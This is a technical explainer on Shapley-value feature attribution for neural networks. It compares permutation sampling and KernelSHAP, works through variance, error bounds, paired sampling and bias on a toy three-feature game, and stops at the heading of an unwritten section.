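# Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP: how many network evaluations each needs to match a reference attribution

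## Shapley values for a network's prediction, and why they are estimated

Shapley values divide a total among the participants who jointly produced it. Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953 for players who gain something by cooperating. In machine learning, the total is a model's prediction and the participants are its input features, such as the pixels of an image. The number of model runs needed to compute the values exactly doubles with each added feature, so people estimate them for all but small inputs.

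Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP are two estimators that work with any model, because they only run it on altered inputs and record the output. Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and reported that it reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs than sampling. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019), Ancona, Öztireli and Gross found that KernelSHAP did worse than sampling on a network that reads handwritten digits. They speculated that its linearity assumption caused this, and that the assumption hurts more as models get more complex.

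### From a network to a game

An attribution method gives each input feature a number meant to represent its share of a single prediction. A classifier has several outputs, so the user has to choose which one to explain. This is usually the score of the highest-scoring class, but a user who wants to know why a digit classifier did not answer "seven" can explain the score for seven instead.

In a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, feature i contributes βᵢxᵢ to the prediction, relative to a feature value of zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) start from this case in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* and note that it does not extend to deep networks, which have too many operations for anyone to determine a feature's role from the parameters. It is still possible to remove features and observe how the output changes.

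Taking a feature away needs a convention, since a network with 784 input pixels will not run on 500. The simplest convention is a baseline, a second input whose values stand in for the missing features. An all-zeros input is a common choice; Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also list the average input, a sample from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy. A coalition S is a subset of the features that keep their actual values while the baseline supplies the rest. Running the network on this hybrid input gives a number, v(S):

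$$v(S) = f(x_S,\; x'_{\bar S})$$

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and S̄ is the set of features outside S. The function v is the game, and the features are its players. The value v(all), with all d features present, is the prediction, and v(none) is the network's output on the baseline. That output need not be zero. Computing each value of v takes one network evaluation, which is a single forward pass. The budget, m, is the number of evaluations used to explain one prediction.

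The choice of baseline can change the Shapley values substantially. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that takes height, weight and gender, and they explain the same man's prediction twice with an all-zeros baseline. Gender gets a Shapley value of 0 when male is coded as 0 and −10 when male is coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. An alternative to a single baseline is to average the output over many baselines from the data, or to draw the missing values from their distribution given the present ones. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that such choices produce very different attributions.

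That dispute is about which game to use, which is a separate question from how closely an estimator approaches the Shapley values of a given game. The single baseline is convenient for studying the second question because v(S) is exact and takes one forward pass, whereas an average over a hundred baselines takes a hundred.

### The formula, on three features

A feature's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in v when the feature joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It usually depends on which features are already there. A toy game with three features makes this concrete. Let zᵢ be 1 when feature i is present and 0 when the baseline replaces it, and let

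$$v = 2z_1 + z_2 + 6z_1z_2z_3$$

| Features present | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Feature 3 has no effect alone or with only one of the other two features, but adding it to both raises v from 3 to 9, so its fair share of the 9 is not obvious. Occlusion, a method that starts from the full input and replaces one feature at a time, gives features 1, 2 and 3 the values 8, 7 and 6. These add up to 21 because occlusion counts the three features' joint effect three times. Adding each feature singly to the baseline gives 2, 1 and 0, which add up to only 3 because the joint effect is missed.

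Shapley's solution is to average the marginal contribution over every coalition that the feature could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

D is the set of all d features and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction gives every coalition size from 0 to d − 1 the same total weight, 1/d, and divides that weight equally among the coalitions of that size. Feature 1 can join the empty coalition (weight 1/3), {2} or {3} (weight 1/6 each), or {2, 3} (weight 1/3). Its marginal contributions there are 2, 2, 2 and 8, so

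$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 8 = 4$$

The same sum gives 3 for feature 2 and 2 for feature 3. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where the players line up in a random order and each joins those ahead of it.

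The values 4, 3 and 2 add up to 9. In general, Shapley values sum to v(all) − v(none). Game theorists call this property efficiency, Ancona and colleagues call it completeness, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. A feature that never changes v, whichever coalition it joins, gets a value of zero (the null player property). *TopoSHAP* (2026) lists these two properties along with symmetry (features that make the same marginal contributions get the same value) and linearity (the values for a sum of two games are the sums of their values). Shapley values are the only attribution that satisfies all four.

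Null players are common in images. If black has the value zero and the baseline is all zeros, a black background pixel is the same whether present or absent. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, however heavily the network relies on that part of the picture. Chen and colleagues list this as a drawback of baselines. They also warn that the null-player property holds for the game but may not hold for the model. When missing values were drawn from their distribution given the present ones, body mass index received high importance in a mortality model that did not use it, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. This cannot happen with a fixed baseline, because a feature that the network ignores never changes v.

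### Additive games and interactions

In an additive game each feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so that

$$u(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

If each feature i changes the prediction by a fixed amount βᵢ, regardless of which other features are present, its Shapley value is βᵢ. With d features, d + 1 network evaluations are then enough to find all the Shapley values: one for the baseline and one for each feature on its own.

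With a fixed baseline, a linear model produces an additive game, and so does any model that sums separate functions of single features, even if those functions are nonlinear. For example, x₁² + sin x₂ is nonlinear, but in the game each feature takes only its actual value or its baseline value, and a straight line can match any function at two points. Requiring the game to be additive is therefore weaker than requiring the model to be linear, which matters for any argument about KernelSHAP's "linearity assumption".

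What keeps a game from being additive is interaction, a part of v that depends on several features jointly. Any game splits into such parts. The part that belongs to a set A of features is

$$\mu(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A|-|B|}\, v(B)$$

This is what remains of v(A) after subtracting what smaller sets within A already account for. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) uses the game theory term for it, the Harsanyi dividend. For all three features of the toy game together, it is 9 − 3 − 2 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 6, and for each of the three pairs it is zero. The order of an interaction is the number of features involved, so this game has one interaction of order three and no pairwise ones.

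Shapley values share out each of these parts equally among its members, a result that *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) traces to Harsanyi's work of 1963:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \ni i} \frac{\mu(A)}{|A|}$$

Feature 1 gets 2 for its effect alone plus a third of the shared 6, for a total of 4. Feature 2 gets 1 plus 2, for a total of 3. Feature 3 has no effect alone, so it gets only its 2 from the shared part. Splitting the shared part equally is a convention about fairness, and other conventions exist. The proportional Shapley value divides each part in proportion to the features' effects alone, which would give 6, 3 and 0 in the toy game. These values also sum to 9, but feature 3 gets 0 even though removing it reduces the output by two thirds.

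### The cost of exact values, and estimates in their place

The Shapley formula needs v for every coalition. The same list of values serves every feature (the eight values in the table were enough for all three features), but the list doubles in length with each feature added. For 18 features it has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 entries. Ancona and colleagues computed the full list for each of 100 predictions from a network that predicts a Parkinson's disease rating from 18 features, which took about 26 million forward passes. They put the practical limit below 20 to 25 features. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so its list would have 2⁷⁸⁴ entries, a 237-digit number and far too many for any hardware to compute.

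Chen and colleagues describe faster exact methods for linear models and for ensembles of decision trees. For the tree ensembles, running time grows with the size of the trees, not exponentially with the number of features. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it in polynomial time in the worst case. For a deep network, the usual approach is to estimate the Shapley values by evaluating v on a random selection of coalitions.

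Such an estimate varies from run to run. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible runs equals the true Shapley values. It is consistent if its estimates converge to the true values as the number of samples grows without limit. Its variance is the average squared distance between a single run's estimate and the average over all possible runs.

An unbiased estimator can still be wrong every time. Suppose we estimate the Shapley value of feature 3 in the toy game by drawing one coalition with the weights in the Shapley formula and reporting the feature's marginal contribution. The estimate is 0 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3, so it averages to the correct value, 2, although no single estimate equals 2. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, split the expected squared error into the variance plus the square of the bias. With the same number of network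 evaluations, a slightly biased estimator with a small variance can therefore have a lower expected squared error than an unbiased one.

Shapley sampling puts the features in random orders, adds them to the baseline one at a time, and averages each feature's marginal contributions. KernelSHAP draws coalitions, records v for each, and fits an additive game to these values by weighted linear regression. The fitted coefficients are its estimates for all the features at once, so it does not compute marginal contributions. With the right weights, the same regression over all eight coalitions in the table returns exactly the Shapley values 4, 3 and 2, even though no additive game can reproduce the table's eight values.

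## Shapley sampling: averaging over random feature orders

The weights in the Shapley formula come from counting orders. If the features join one at a time, the members of a coalition S can arrive ahead of feature i in |S|! different orders, and the remaining features can follow it in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. The product of these two numbers, divided by the d! possible orders of all the features, is the weight of S. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders:

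$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\bigr]$$

Here π is an order and Pᵢ(π) is the set of features ahead of i in that order. This version is useful because random orders are easy to produce. Shuffling a list of features takes almost no time and makes every order equally likely. Exact values are still no easier to compute, since 784 pixels have even more orders than coalitions.

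*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) traces random sampling of this kind to Mann and Shapley, who applied it in 1960 to voting in the American electoral college. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009) developed it for cooperative games in general. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) used sampling to explain the predictions of classifiers, and *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) refined the algorithm.

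### The algorithm

1. Run the network on the baseline to get v(none) and on the actual input to get v(all).
2. Shuffle the features into a random order.
3. Start from the baseline. Following the order, switch one feature at a time to its actual value, and run the network after each switch.
4. Record how much each feature's switch changed v.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for n independent orders and average the n changes recorded for each feature.

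In the toy game from the previous section, v = 2z₁ + z₂ + 6z₁z₂z₃, the order 2, 3, 1 takes v from 0 to 1, then leaves it at 1, then raises it to 9. Feature 2 gets 1, feature 3 gets 0 and feature 1 gets 8. The game has only six orders:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
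| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| average | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The feature that comes last in an order gets the full joint effect of 6, plus any effect it has alone. Averaging over all six orders gives the Shapley values 4, 3 and 2, which no single order gives.

Every row adds up to 9. The changes along an order always sum to v(all) − v(none), because each intermediate value of v is added once and subtracted once. Estimates from complete orders therefore have the correct total after just one order, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual values are accurate.

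### The number of evaluations

The first order takes d + 1 evaluations, one for the baseline and one after each switch. Every later order starts from the same baseline and ends at the same full input, so it adds only d − 1. For n orders the budget is

$$m = n(d-1) + 2$$

Computing each marginal contribution from scratch would take 2d evaluations per order. Mitchell and colleagues point out that switching the features in order and reusing each value saves about half of these, because the value after one switch is also the value before the next.

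On an MNIST image, the first order takes 785 forward passes and each later one takes 783. A limit of 10,000 passes allows 12 complete orders, or 12 samples per pixel. Pixels that equal their baseline value have Shapley values of zero, so leaving them out lowers d and reduces the number of passes per order.

### Variance and the central limit theorem

Since every order is equally likely, a feature's expected marginal contribution in one random order is its Shapley value. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any number of orders, including one. Let σᵢ² be the variance of feature i's marginal contribution across orders. With n independent orders, the variance of the estimate is

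$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n}$$

Because the estimate is unbiased, its variance is also its expected squared error. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

For feature 3 of the toy game, which gets 6 in a third of the orders and 0 in the rest, the variance is 36/3 − 2² = 8. Features 1 and 2 have the same variance, because each also gets the shared 6 in a third of the orders and its effect alone is the same in every order. Summed over the three features, the expected squared error of one order is 24. Here every order has a squared error of exactly 24. For example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives 2, 1 and 6, while the Shapley values are 4, 3 and 2, so the squared errors are 4, 4 and 16. For n independent orders, the expected sum is 24/n. Sampling is not worthwhile in a game this small. Three orders take eight evaluations,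 which is enough to fill in the whole table of v, and still leave an expected squared error of 8.

All of this error comes from interactions. An additive game has none, so one order gives its exact Shapley values. If the game has a single interaction, of order a and size c, the last of its members to join gets c and the others get nothing, although each should get c/a. The summed squared error of one order is then

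$$\left(c - \frac{c}{a}\right)^2 + (a-1)\left(\frac{c}{a}\right)^2 = c^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{a}\right)$$

For c = 6 and a = 3, this is again 24. With the same c, an interaction between two features would give 18, and one among a hundred features almost 36, so the size of c matters much more here than the number of interacting features. The errors also stay among those features, because no other feature receives any part of c in any order.

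By the central limit theorem, the estimate is approximately normal for large n, with mean φᵢ and variance σᵢ²/n. The n changes recorded for a feature can therefore also be used to measure the estimate's uncertainty. If s is their standard deviation, an approximate 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 s/√n. For feature 3 in the toy game, where σ is about 2.83, a hundred orders give an interval of about ±0.55.

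### Sampling each feature separately

The 2014 algorithm of Štrumbelj and Kononenko samples each feature separately instead of walking through whole orders. For one sample of feature i, it draws a random order and a random instance from the data. It then builds two inputs in which the features ahead of i have their actual values and the features behind it have the random instance's values. The inputs differ only in feature i, which has its actual value in one and the instance's value in the other. The sample is the difference between the two outputs. Because the instance changes from sample to sample, the estimates converge to the Shapley values of a game that averages over many baselines, without computing that average for any one coalition. With a single baseline, the procedure uses that baseline for every sample.

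This takes two evaluations per sample, so n samples for each of d features cost 2dn, about twice as much as n whole orders. What the extra cost buys is the freedom to give some features more samples than others. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first take a minimum number of samples for every feature and estimate each variance from them. They then give each further sample to the feature for which it lowers the expected squared error most, which is the one with the largest value of

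$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i} - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i + 1}$$

where mᵢ is the number of samples that feature i already has. Features whose marginal contributions hardly vary get few samples beyond the minimum.

Suppose that the marginal contributions of k of the d features each have variance σ², and those of the other features never vary. Sampling whole orders spreads evaluations evenly over all d features, so the summed squared error at a budget of m evaluations is about dkσ²/m. Sampling features separately can put nearly all of its m/2 samples into the k varying features, if the initial samples are a small part of the budget. Its error is then about 2k²σ²/m, which is lower when fewer than about half of the features vary. Its squared error is a fifth of that from whole orders when a tenth of the features vary, and twice as large when all of them vary equally.

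Separate samples come from different orders, so their averages do not generally add up to v(all) − v(none). Chen and colleagues describe correcting this by dividing the difference equally among all the features. The correction introduces no bias and never increases the Euclidean distance between the set of estimates and the true Shapley values.

### How many orders guarantee a given error

Castro, Gómez and Tejada based their error bound on the central limit theorem. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that the theorem describes the limit as the number of sampled orders goes to infinity. With a finite number of orders and an unknown distribution of marginal contributions, a user cannot tell how far the estimate's distribution is from normal, so a nominal 95% interval may contain the Shapley value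 less than 95% of the time.

Interactions among many features can cause this kind of failure. Suppose a feature's only interaction is with 99 others, and it receives the joint effect only when it comes last of the 100, which happens in 1% of orders. After 50 orders, the chance that it has never come last is 60%. In that case all 50 recorded changes are equal, so s is zero and the confidence interval is a single point at the wrong value.

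Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, checked the theorem on a four-feature game by running the sampler repeatedly at sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. The standard deviation of the estimates closely matched the prediction. This only weakly supports the confidence intervals, because the variance of an average of independent samples falls exactly as 1/n at any sample size, whatever the distribution. The standard deviation would therefore match the prediction even where the normal approximation is poor.

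The bounds that Maleki and colleagues offer hold for any finite number of orders. One of them needs only the range r of a feature's marginal contributions, which is the difference between the largest and the smallest. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most δ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)\, r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

If the network's output is a probability, marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, so r is at most 2. To keep the error of one feature below 0.01 with 95% probability, the formula gives 73,778 orders, or about 58 million forward passes on an MNIST image. The same orders can be used for every pixel, but the 95% applies to each pixel separately. Dividing δ by 784 extends the guarantee to all 784 pixels at once and raises the number to 207,066 orders.

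These numbers cover the worst case for that range, in which marginal contributions jump between the two extremes. If the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives n ≥ σ²/(δε²). For a pixel whose marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.02, that is 80 orders, or about 63,000 passes. The normal approximation gives 16 orders. The guarantee for 80 orders holds only if σ is known. A user who estimates σ from the same orders can underestimate it if rare, large contributions have not yet appeared, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

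Maleki and colleagues also derive a bound for features whose marginal contributions have a range far larger than the Shapley value. The error in this bound grows only with the square root of r, but its constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many orders are needed.

### Pairing each order with its reverse

Paired sampling follows each random order by its reverse, so a feature that joins late in one, when most of the others are present, joins early in the other, when most are absent. The first order takes d + 1 evaluations and its reverse adds d − 1, for a total of 2d, the same as two independent orders.

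When no interaction involves more than two features, one such pair gives the exact Shapley values, whichever order the sampler happens to draw. The documentation of Lundberg's SHAP software stated this without proof. Mayer and Wüthrich found no proof in the literature and supplied one, which is short. A game of this kind has the form

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i + \sum_{\{i,k\} \subseteq S} \gamma_{ik}$$

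where γᵢₖ is the interaction between features i and k. When feature j joins, v changes by βⱼ plus the interactions of j with the features already present. In the original order these are the features ahead of j, and in the reverse they are the features that were behind it. Between them, the two orders count each of j's interactions exactly once. The average of the two changes is therefore

$$\beta_j + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k \ne j} \gamma_{jk}$$

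This is the Shapley value, because Shapley values split each two-feature interaction equally. For 784 pixels, the pair takes 1,568 evaluations. The game may have up to 306,936 two-feature interactions, but the pair gives exact Shapley values without determining any interaction individually. If two different pairs give different estimates, the game must therefore have an interaction of order three or higher.

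The toy game has a joint effect of 6, which the order 1, 2, 3 assigns to feature 3 and its reverse assigns to feature 1. Averaging the two orders gives 5, 1 and 3, while the Shapley values are 4, 3 and 2. The summed squared error is 6. It is the same for any order paired with its reverse, because the first and last features each get 3 from the joint effect and the middle one gets nothing. Two independent orders have an expected summed squared error of 12, so pairing halves the expected error without extra network evaluations.

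Pairing helps less with higher-order interactions. If a game's only interaction has order a, the same calculation shows that the expected squared error with pairing is (a − 2)/(a − 1) times the error with the same number of independent feature orders. This factor is 0 for interactions of order two, 1/2 for order three and 8/9 for order ten.

Whether pairing helps in general depends on the correlation ρᵢ between a feature's marginal contributions in an order and in its reverse. Mitchell and colleagues give the general formula for paired samples, which for n orders arranged in n/2 pairs becomes

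$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n}(1 + \rho_i)$$

In the toy game, ρ is −1/2. When no interaction involves more than two features, ρ is −1 for every feature whose contributions vary. It can also be positive, as in a three-feature game where v is 0 for the empty coalition, 1 for any single feature, −1 for any two and 0 for all three. By symmetry, all the Shapley values are zero. Every order gives its first and last features 1 and its middle feature −2, so reversing the order leaves each feature's contribution unchanged and ρ is 1. The second order of each pair therefore adds no information, and the expected squared error is twice that of the same number of independent orders.

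Games like this seem to be uncommon in practice. Mitchell and colleagues compared paired orders with four other established samplers, including plain random orders, on gradient-boosted tree models for six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features. Paired orders had the lowest error against exact Shapley values on all six. However, the trees had a maximum depth of six, so the games could not contain interactions among more than six features. A deep network has no such limit, and pairing may gain much less if the network's interactions involve many features.

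## KernelSHAP: a weighted regression on sampled coalitions

Shapley sampling uses each value of v recorded partway through an order to estimate the attributions of only two features, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. KernelSHAP fits an additive game to v, which uses each value to estimate the attributions of all the features at once.

### The regression problem

The residual of a coalition is the part of v(S) that the additive game does not reproduce. KernelSHAP minimizes a weighted sum of squared residuals over all coalitions except the empty and the full one:

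$$\min_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d} \sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\text{none}) - \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i\Bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$$

The weight μ(S) of a coalition with s features is the Shapley kernel:

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}$$

The formula divides by zero when s = 0 or s = d, which makes the weight infinite. Lundberg and Lee therefore require the additive game to match v exactly on the baseline and on the full input. The first match fixes the intercept at v(none), and the second fixes the sum of the coefficients. A program can use the second condition to eliminate one coefficient and then solve an ordinary regression for the other d − 1. Some programs instead use a large finite weight, such as 10,000 in a demonstration notebook for Lundberg's SHAP software and 1,000,000 in Captum, a library for explaining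 PyTorch models.

Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau showed in 1988 that the Shapley values are the solution to a suitably weighted least-squares problem. Lundberg and Lee later reached the same result from LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs on masked copies of the input. LIME's weights were chosen heuristically and do not produce Shapley values, so Lundberg and Lee derived weights that do. They noted that they had found the parallel result in econometrics while preparing their paper. Their contribution was to turn the regression into a practical estimator for model explanations. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, judges Lundberg and Lee's proof incomplete and supplies a full one.

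The core of the argument is short. Subtract a constant from v so that v(none) = 0. For any weights that depend only on a coalition's size, the solution of the constrained problem is

$$\beta_i = \frac{v(\text{all})}{d} + c \sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu(S)\Bigl(z_i - \frac{s}{d}\Bigr) v(S)$$

where zᵢ is 1 if S contains feature i and 0 otherwise, and c is a constant. The value v(S) thus enters βᵢ with a factor proportional to μ(S)(d − s) if S contains i, and to −μ(S)s if it does not. In the Shapley formula, the corresponding factors are

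$$\frac{1}{s\binom{d}{s}} \quad \text{and} \quad -\frac{1}{(d-s)\binom{d}{s}}$$

The two pairs agree, up to a common constant, exactly when μ(S) is proportional to the Shapley kernel.

### Why small and large coalitions weigh most

The kernel favors very small and very large coalitions, partly because the binomial coefficient divides the weight of each size among all coalitions of that size. There are 784 ways to keep a single pixel of an MNIST image, but the number of ways to keep half of them has 235 digits, so each half-size coalition gets almost no weight.

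Dividing by s(d − s) gives the smallest and largest coalition sizes more total weight than the middle ones. Since the sum of the coefficients is fixed, v(S) only helps distinguish the features in S from those outside it. A coalition of size s separates s(d − s) pairs of features, which is 783 pairs for a single pixel and 153,664 for half the image. Middle sizes would therefore dominate the fit without the division, which gives every size the same overall influence on the coefficients, as in the Shapley formula. The total weight of the single-pixel coalitions is then 196 times that of the half-size ones.

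### The three-feature game, solved exactly

The toy game v = 2z₁ + z₂ + 6z₁z₂z₃ has six coalitions between the baseline and the full input. The kernel weight is 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3 for coalitions of size one and 2/(3 · 2 · 1) = 1/3 for coalitions of size two, so all six have equal weight.

The coefficients must sum to 9, so the fitted value for coalition {2, 3} is 9 − β₁. Since v is 2 for {1} and 1 for {2, 3}, their squared residuals are (β₁ − 2)² and (β₁ − 8)², and the sum of these is smallest at β₁ = 5. The other two complementary pairs give β₂ = 4 and β₃ = 3 in the same way. These three values sum to 12, which is 3 too many. Because the three sums of squares have the same curvature, lowering each coefficient by 1 meets the constraint with the smallest increase in squared error. The resulting coefficients are 4, 3 and 2, which are the Shapley values.

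| Coalition | v | Fitted value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

The additive game is off by 2 or 4 on all six values, but its coefficients are still exactly right. KernelSHAP therefore works even when v is not additive, as long as the regression uses the right weights and the constraint. An unconstrained regression with equal weights on all eight coalitions gives 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which sum to only 7.5.

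### Sampling the coalitions

The exact regression needs v for every coalition, so it costs as much as the Shapley formula. Covert and Lee describe the sampled version as an exact solution to an approximate problem. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the baseline and on the actual input.
2. Draw a size s between 1 and d − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), and then draw a coalition of that size, each with equal probability.
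3. Run the network on that coalition and record v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n coalitions.
5. Fit the additive game to the n values by least squares, with the coefficients constrained to sum to v(all) − v(none).

The fit in step 5 gives every draw the same weight, because the sampling probabilities already follow the kernel. The budget is m = n + 2. For 784 pixels, about 14% of the draws contain either one pixel or all but one. About 41% have at most ten pixels present or at most ten missing.

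Write each drawn coalition as a column vector zₖ of ones and zeros, and let **1** be the vector of d ones. Define

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k z_k^{\top}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k\bigl(v(z_k) - v(\text{none})\bigr)$$

The entry of Â for features i and j is the share of draws that contain both. The estimate is then

$$\hat\beta = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(\text{all}) + v(\text{none})}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

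The fraction shifts the ordinary least-squares solution so that the coefficients have the required sum. Solving the equations takes no further network evaluations.

### How many coalitions the fit needs

The regression has d unknown coefficients, and the constraint gives one equation, so the sample must include at least d − 1 coalitions whose vectors, together with the full coalition's vector, are linearly independent. Mayer and Wüthrich eliminate one coefficient and state the same condition as a requirement that the remaining regression have full rank, d − 1. For 784 pixels, this means at least 783 coalitions, or 785 evaluations including the baseline and the full input. Shapley sampling needs the same number of evaluations for its first ordering of the pixels.

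Even with enough coalitions, the regression may not determine every coefficient. In the toy game, the coalitions {1} and {2, 3} are complements. They determine β₁ = 5 and β₂ + β₃ = 4, but not how the 4 is split between features 2 and 3. The coalitions {1} and {2} determine all three coefficients, as 2, 1 and 6. The closed form fails even here, because feature 3 is in neither coalition and Â therefore has no inverse. A program that first eliminates a coefficient still finds the solution.

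With exactly d − 1 suitable coalitions, the additive game fits every sampled value exactly. If these are the intermediate coalitions of a single feature order, the coefficients must equal the changes in v from each step to the next, so the regression returns the same numbers as Shapley sampling with that order. The coalitions {2} and {2, 3} give 8, 1 and 0, the marginal contributions in the order 2, 3, 1.

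With fewer coalitions, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well, and the software's rule for choosing among them determines the answer. If the toy game's only sampled coalition is {1}, then β₁ = 2 and the other two coefficients must sum to 7. A solver that picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients reports 3.5 for each. This can easily arise with Captum's *KernelShap*, which takes 25 samples by default, too few for any input with more than 26 features. A user can stay within that limit by supplying a mask that groups features, such as one that divides an image into a few large regions.

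Random draws can also repeat coalitions or miss ones needed for a unique fit. In the toy game, the fit is not unique if all n draws come from the same complementary pair. This happens with probability 3¹⁻ⁿ, which is one third for two draws and 1 in 19,683 for ten. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that the probability of a non-unique fit is positive for every n, in any game.

### Bias and the unbiased version

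Covert and Lee left open whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, because Â and b̂ come from the same draws, which makes the average of Â⁻¹b̂ hard to work out. Mayer and Wüthrich settle the question in a narrow sense. The estimator has no unique value on some draws, so its average is not well defined and it cannot be unbiased. Covert and Lee tested by experiment the more practical question of whether it is noticeably biased on the draws where it does have a unique value.

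For comparison, they constructed a version that is provably unbiased. The sampling distribution is known, so the matrix that Â estimates can be computed exactly. Its diagonal entries are 1/2, and its other entries all equal a single number that depends only on d. Unbiased KernelSHAP uses this exact matrix A and estimates only b from the draws, with

$$\bar b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k\, v(z_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}\,v(\text{none})$$

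The estimate depends linearly on this average, so its expected value equals the true Shapley values. It can be computed after even a single draw.

Covert and Lee ran both versions 250 times on one prediction of a model trained on census income data, and compared the results with values from a run long enough to converge. Variance made up nearly all of the error in both versions. KernelSHAP had almost no bias and a much lower variance than the unbiased version. They then repeated the measurement on 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 100 runs of 256 samples each. The mean variances were:

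| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 0.0208 | 0.0125 | 0.2561 |
| Unbiased, paired | 0.0068 | 0.0066 | 0.0062 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |

KernelSHAP's squared bias rounded to 0.0000 on all three datasets. The unbiased version's measured squared bias was as high as 0.0026, although its true bias is zero. The average of 100 runs still has one hundredth of a single run's variance, which accounts for the measured values almost exactly (0.2561/100 is 0.0026).

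KernelSHAP's advantage over the unbiased version is easiest to see in an additive game, where its estimate is exact as soon as the rank condition holds because the random variations in Â and b̂ cancel. In the unbiased version only b̂ varies, so the estimate stays noisy. The unbiased version's variance depends on the size of v itself, while KernelSHAP's depends on the residuals.

The unbiased version can still have lower error when the residuals are large compared with v. In the toy game, its expected squared error, summed over the features, is 17/n, while KernelSHAP's approaches 60/n for large n. Adding 100 to every value of v leaves the Shapley values and KernelSHAP's error unchanged but raises the unbiased version's error to about 62,000/n, because b̄ subtracts v(none) only on average, not in each draw. This may explain some of the gap that Covert and Lee measured. Pairing each coalition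 with its complement cancels any such constant, and on the German credit data it cut the unbiased version's variance by a factor of about 40. The measurements support KernelSHAP over this unbiased estimator, but they do not show that removing the bias must increase the variance so much.

### The limit theorem

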